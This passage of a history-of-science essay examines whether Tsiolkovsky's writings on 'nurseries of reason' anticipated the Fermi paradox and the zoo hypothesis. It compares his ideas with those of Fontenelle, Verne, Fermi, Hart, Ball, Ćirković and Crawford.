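The word also suggests a closed border, an idea that only the 1935 essay comes close to. Lytkin writes that we "have been spared intervention", which agrees with the passage about planets left without interference but not with the secret corrections of 1930 or the watchful mother of 1928. Tsiolkovsky's own term, nurseries of reason, fits better because the owner of a nursery tends the plants, pulls up the failures and intends to use the rest.

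## Whether he anticipated Fermi and the zoo hypothesis

Few people read what Tsiolkovsky wrote about nurseries of reason before the 1990s, when historians noticed how much his reasoning resembled arguments Western astronomers had made in the 1970s. In 1995 Lytkin and two co-authors credited him with anticipating the Fermi paradox and offering his own solution. In 2000 Finney and colleagues added that he had anticipated the answers published by the American astronomers John Ball in 1973 and Thomas Kuiper and Mark Morris in 1977. Webb (2015), in *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens . . . Where Is Everybody?*, suggested that a fairer name for the paradox would be the "Tsiolkovsky–Fermi–Viewing–Hart paradox", after four people who he thought had discovered it independently. David Viewing, an English engineer, and Michael Hart, an American astrophysicist, both published on the problem in 1975.

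Asking where the visitors are, treating their absence as evidence that no extraterrestrials exist, and proposing the zoo hypothesis are three separate steps, so Tsiolkovsky might deserve credit for one and not the others.

### What he printed, and who asked before him

The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković wrote in *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) that Tsiolkovsky was the first to discuss the argument in print. Ćirković's later book *The Great Silence* (2018) gives the year as 1933, at least in the Serbian edition, *Velika tišina* (2020). That year is wrong, because the 1933 reply to sceptics is a typescript with no known printing from Tsiolkovsky's lifetime, and Tsiolkovsky had already raised the question in print in his 1928 pamphlet. Webb also relies on the 1933 typescript, together with the 1934 essay on planets around other suns, and does not mention the pamphlet.

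Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XI* describes Tsiolkovsky's 1933 paper as a dialogue with himself, which would make him the inventor of both the sceptics' argument and the reply. But he attributed the objections to other people, so the inference from "no visitors" to "nobody there" may have come from opponents he did not name.

Tsiolkovsky was also not the first to raise the question in print. The Wikipedia article *Fermi paradox* lists two earlier writers, Bernard de Fontenelle in 1686 and Jules Verne in 1865. In Fontenelle's *Conversations on the Plurality of Worlds*, the narrator suggests to a marquise that people may one day travel between the Earth and the Moon. She objects that the Moon's inhabitants would already have come here. He replies that Europeans took six thousand years to reach America because they first had to perfect navigation. Fontenelle's book therefore contains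 both the objection Tsiolkovsky faced in 1933 and the comparison with America that Tsiolkovsky used to answer it.

The date for Verne seems to be wrong. *From the Earth to the Moon* appeared in 1865, but the exchange that fits best is in its sequel, *Around the Moon*, which a newspaper serialized in 1869. One of the travellers asks why the Moon's inhabitants, if they exist, have never fired a projectile at the Earth. Another replies that perhaps they did, thousands of years before there were any people, and that it now lies at the bottom of the sea. Tsiolkovsky said that Verne first got him thinking about space travel, so he may well have read this exchange.

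Fontenelle and Verne wrote about the Moon, whose people might be no more advanced than we are. Tsiolkovsky asked about the whole universe, where some of the inhabitants must have had far longer to develop space travel, so their absence is much harder to explain. He may have been the first to publish the question in that form.

### From Fermi's question to Hart's argument

Fermi's own contribution was a remark he made at lunch in the summer of 1950. He and the physicists Edward Teller, Herbert York and Emil Konopinski had been talking about flying saucers and a *New Yorker* cartoon that blamed aliens for the disappearance of New York's dustbins. Fermi joked that the theory was a good one because it explained both the saucers and the missing dustbins. Later, over the meal, he asked where everybody was. York remembered him making quick estimates and concluding that visitors should have come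 long ago and many times over, but Fermi never published the estimates.

Robert Gray argued in 2015 that the Fermi paradox is neither Fermi's nor a paradox. In his view, Fermi doubted only that anyone could travel between the stars, and it was Hart who concluded that no extraterrestrials exist. York's recollections partly support Gray. York remembered Fermi suggesting that interstellar flight might be impossible or not worth the effort, or that civilizations might not last long enough to manage it. Ćirković replies that an idea can develop beyond the work of the person it is named after, just as nobody now learns about the solar system from Copernicus's book. He also shows that people were discussing the problem between 1950 and 1975. The Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovsky discussed it in 1962 and the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem in 1964. The British astronomer Fred Hoyle also mentioned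 it in a 1964 lecture and credited it to Teller.

Ćirković is right that the problem deserves an answer whoever thought of it, but Gray's distinction is useful for tracing its history. If Fermi took the absence of visitors as evidence about travel, then the sceptics of 1933, whom Tsiolkovsky was arguing against, were closer to the modern paradox than Fermi was, because they took that absence as evidence that extraterrestrials don't exist.

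Hart argued the sceptics' case in earnest. He started from "Fact A", that no intelligent beings from outer space are on Earth now, and considered four kinds of explanation: travel might be infeasible, the extraterrestrials might have chosen not to come, they might not have had time, or they might have come without our noticing. He rejected all four and concluded that ours is the first civilization in the Galaxy. Most of Tsiolkovsky's answers fit this scheme. His higher beings mostly choose to stay away, in 1933 he also said that the time had not yet come, and the letters in the clouds would count as a visit that no one else noticed.

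Tsiolkovsky most clearly lacked Hart's argument that visitors have had enough time to reach us. Settlers would spread more slowly than their ships travel, because they might stop for many generations at each star, but Ćirković still estimates that settling the whole Galaxy would take only 10⁶ to 10⁸ years, while the Earth is about 4.5 × 10⁹ years old. He also cites an estimate that the median Earth-like planet is 1.9 billion years older than ours, which gives a typical civilization a head start many times longer than it needs to settle the Galaxy.

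Tsiolkovsky had some of what he needed for this calculation, since he believed that some planets were older than the Earth and that journeys could take thousands of years. But he thought the Earth was newly formed, and he never compared its age with the time needed to spread through a galaxy, so he could still say in 1933 that visitors were merely late.

He also never treated the absence of visitors as a reason to doubt that higher beings exist. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, credits Viewing with being the first to make the paradox explicit. Tsiolkovsky had stated the expectation and the contrary observation side by side 47 years earlier, and if that is enough, he preceded Viewing. But Crawford's credit is fair if a paradox also requires some willingness to give up the expectation, because Tsiolkovsky was certain of his higher beings and wanted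 only to know why they stayed away.

### Ball's zoo and Tsiolkovsky's nursery

In 1973 Ball proposed that intelligent life may be almost everywhere and has set us aside "as part of a wilderness area or zoo". He reasoned that the civilizations with the best technology will control the others and may choose to leave some places undeveloped, as we do with national parks. Tsiolkovsky's account has the same outline, since his higher beings are common and able to visit us but unwilling to.

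Their motives differ, however, because people keep a wilderness for its own sake or for the pleasure of watching it, while Tsiolkovsky's higher beings expect the Earth to give them new and better life. Kuiper and Morris came closer to this in *Science* in 1977. They argued that if a superior civilization shared its knowledge with us too early, we would absorb it and stop producing anything original, so extraterrestrials who wanted something new from us would wait. Tsiolkovsky's higher beings wait for new hereditary stock rather than new ideas, but the reasoning is nearly the same, so the claim that he anticipated later answers is strongest here.

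The parallel with the zoo hypothesis is weaker on concealment. Ball predicted that we would never find the extraterrestrials, because they do not want us to and have the technology to prevent it. If Tsiolkovsky's higher beings wrote in the evening sky over Kaluga, they were much less careful. They more closely resemble the extraterrestrials in the "leaky" embargo that James Deardorff proposed in 1986. Those avoid official contact but let a few people see them, preferably people whom nobody will believe.

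A wilderness area also has no required end date, whereas the isolation Tsiolkovsky describes is temporary. It ends with contact if humankind improves sufficiently, or with painless extermination if humankind proves hopeless. Crawford suggests "nursery hypothesis" as a better name for a related explanation that the astronomer and novelist David Brin favoured in 1983. Tsiolkovsky had called such planets nurseries about fifty years earlier.

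He also explains better than Ball why the Earth was left alone early in its history. Park keepers might well spare a planet with interesting animals, but it is less obvious why they would spare one that had only microbes for most of its history. Beings who wanted an independent line of life would have to leave it alone from the beginning.

Centauri Dreams' *Life Elsewhere?* (2024) names Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937) as the first suggestion that advanced races might watch younger ones without interfering. Tsiolkovsky was earlier, since in 1928 he published the idea that higher beings keep out of sight for fear of religious fanaticism. But his sentence about planets left without interference, which most resembles Ball's hypothesis, comes from the 1935 essay, which first appeared in print eight years after Ball's article.

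In *The Great Silence*, Ćirković does not connect Tsiolkovsky with the zoo hypothesis. He says Tsiolkovsky looked for the solution to Fermi's paradox in a half-mystical transcendence of all conscious beings, and compares this to recent proposals that advanced civilizations pass into some state in which we can no longer detect them. He groups the zoo hypothesis separately, with explanations in which extraterrestrials are here or nearby. Transcendence does not fit Tsiolkovsky's essays on the missing visitors, where the higher beings have bodies, offspring and elected presidents. Ćirković may have had in mind the recollections of Tsiolkovsky's friend Alexander Chizhevsky, who reported him saying that humankind would eventually turn into radiation.

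### Earlier, but not influential

None of this suggests that Fermi, Hart or Ball got the idea from Tsiolkovsky. The 1928 pamphlet was in Russian, and he had published it himself in a provincial town. The US Air Force translated his "Living Beings in the Cosmos" in 1966, so an American could have read about the higher beings before Ball wrote, but nobody has shown that Ball or Hart did.

Influence in the Soviet Union is more plausible. Gindilis and Gurvits (2019), in *SETI in Russia, USSR and the post-Soviet space*, give Tsiolkovsky an especially important place in the early history of Russian thought about extraterrestrials, but they mention only his ideas on spaceflight. They trace the modern Soviet search to a 1959 article in *Nature* by Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison on radio communication between stars, and to the enthusiasm for space that followed the first Sputnik. Shklovsky prepared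 his book *Universe, Life, Intelligence* for the fifth anniversary of that launch. Tsiolkovsky had helped to inspire the people who built the rockets, so he contributed indirectly to the search as an engineer, but no one has documented that his question about the missing visitors played a part.

### The kind neighbour

The most common objection to the zoo hypothesis is that one dissenting civilization would end the silence. Behind it is a principle that Ćirković takes from Brin and calls non-exclusivity, which holds that a good explanation of the silence should rest on few independent causes. Nuclear self-destruction would have to happen separately on each planet, whereas one burst of gamma rays could sterilize a large part of the Galaxy at once. The zoo hypothesis does badly by this standard because every civilization has to adopt the same policy and keep to it.

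Free Astronomy Magazine (2024) objects that the zoo would need a sort of government to give the advanced civilizations orders. This would not have troubled Tsiolkovsky, who believed in such a government. His union of planets would make one decision in place of many separate ones, giving the civilizations' behavior the common cause that Ball's hypothesis lacks.

But the union would have to enforce its decision. A dissenter ten light years away, travelling at one per cent of light speed, could be here in a thousand years, while a government on the far side of the Milky Way would not hear of it for tens of thousands of years. The union would therefore need guards close to the Earth. It could easily supply them, because Tsiolkovsky allowed only about a thousand nurseries in the known universe, but the guards would have to stay loyal for some four billion years. Centauri Dreams' *Galactic ‘Nature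 Preserves’ over Deep Time* (2024) quotes another objection, that anyone who wants to keep others out of a region has to tell them so, and that firing on their ships may start a war. This is less of a problem for Tsiolkovsky, whose civilizations already belong to the union and would know its rules.

It is harder to explain why they all joined. Each independent civilization would have to agree to the union, so this explanation still assumes an unlikely uniformity. Tsiolkovsky never discussed this, but his comparison with a gardener suggests an answer. If the first higher beings cleared most other planets and settled them with their own kind, then most civilizations descend from a few ancestors and might have inherited their agreement. This would also explain why they value a few independent worlds. But it requires the extermination of nearly every other living world. The descendants would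 also have to keep the same values while out of touch with one another for millions of years, whereas human colonies have drifted away from their founders in a few generations.

Tsiolkovsky's ethics make dissent even more likely. In his universe the dissenter could be a kind neighbour, rather than the conqueror or careless youngster that writers on the zoo hypothesis usually imagine. Any higher being who feared for its own atoms, and thought that the Earth's late fruits did not justify its pain, would have good reason to come and stop it. The union would then have to use force against somebody acting on the union's own principles.

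### The zoo hypothesis or nothing

Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2023), in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations down to the zoo …?*, argue that only two solutions to the Fermi paradox remain: technological civilizations are extremely rare or absent in the Galaxy, or they exist and are deliberately hiding from us. Tsiolkovsky and his sceptics disagreed along similar lines in 1933.

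*A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) offers a third possibility, that civilizations exist but their technology never becomes very impressive. It treats the zoo hypothesis as rather extreme and prefers the most mundane explanation that is physically feasible. Limits on technology would leave less for our telescopes to detect, and might also leave civilizations with little reason to explore the Galaxy. Civilizations would not need a common policy, because the same physics limits them all. But the limits would have to be severe. Even ships as slow as Tsiolkovsky's would be fast enough to explore the Galaxy, so the proposal depends on nearly every civilization losing interest or being unable to keep going.

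Crawford has since become more doubtful about the zoo hypothesis. He still thinks it is the most plausible way to reconcile the existence of many civilizations with the lack of evidence for them, but he sees no reason why they should all obey the same rules. He concludes that civilizations are probably rare. Like Tsiolkovsky, he thinks the most telling fact is that nobody has taken over the Earth.

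Crawford also proposes a way to test the zoo hypothesis, which critics have long dismissed as untestable. Any civilization that works in space produces debris, and starlight would push the smallest pieces into interstellar space. These would be specks of unusual alloys about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Some would drift into our solar system and settle in the Moon's soil, even if their makers had never come near us. A quarantine that could turn back every ship might be unable to stop this dust. On the most optimistic assumptions, he calculates, about ten billion civilizations have arisen in the Galaxy, or one for every ten stars.

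Tsiolkovsky expected even more than that, with at least one inhabited planet for every sun and most of the population living in artificial dwellings in space, so his universe should be unusually dusty. If careful searches of lunar soil found no such specks, that would count more heavily against his crowded cosmos than against a version of the zoo hypothesis with only a few civilizations watching us. If they did find some, we would know that somebody had been building in space, but not whether the builders had noticed the Earth.
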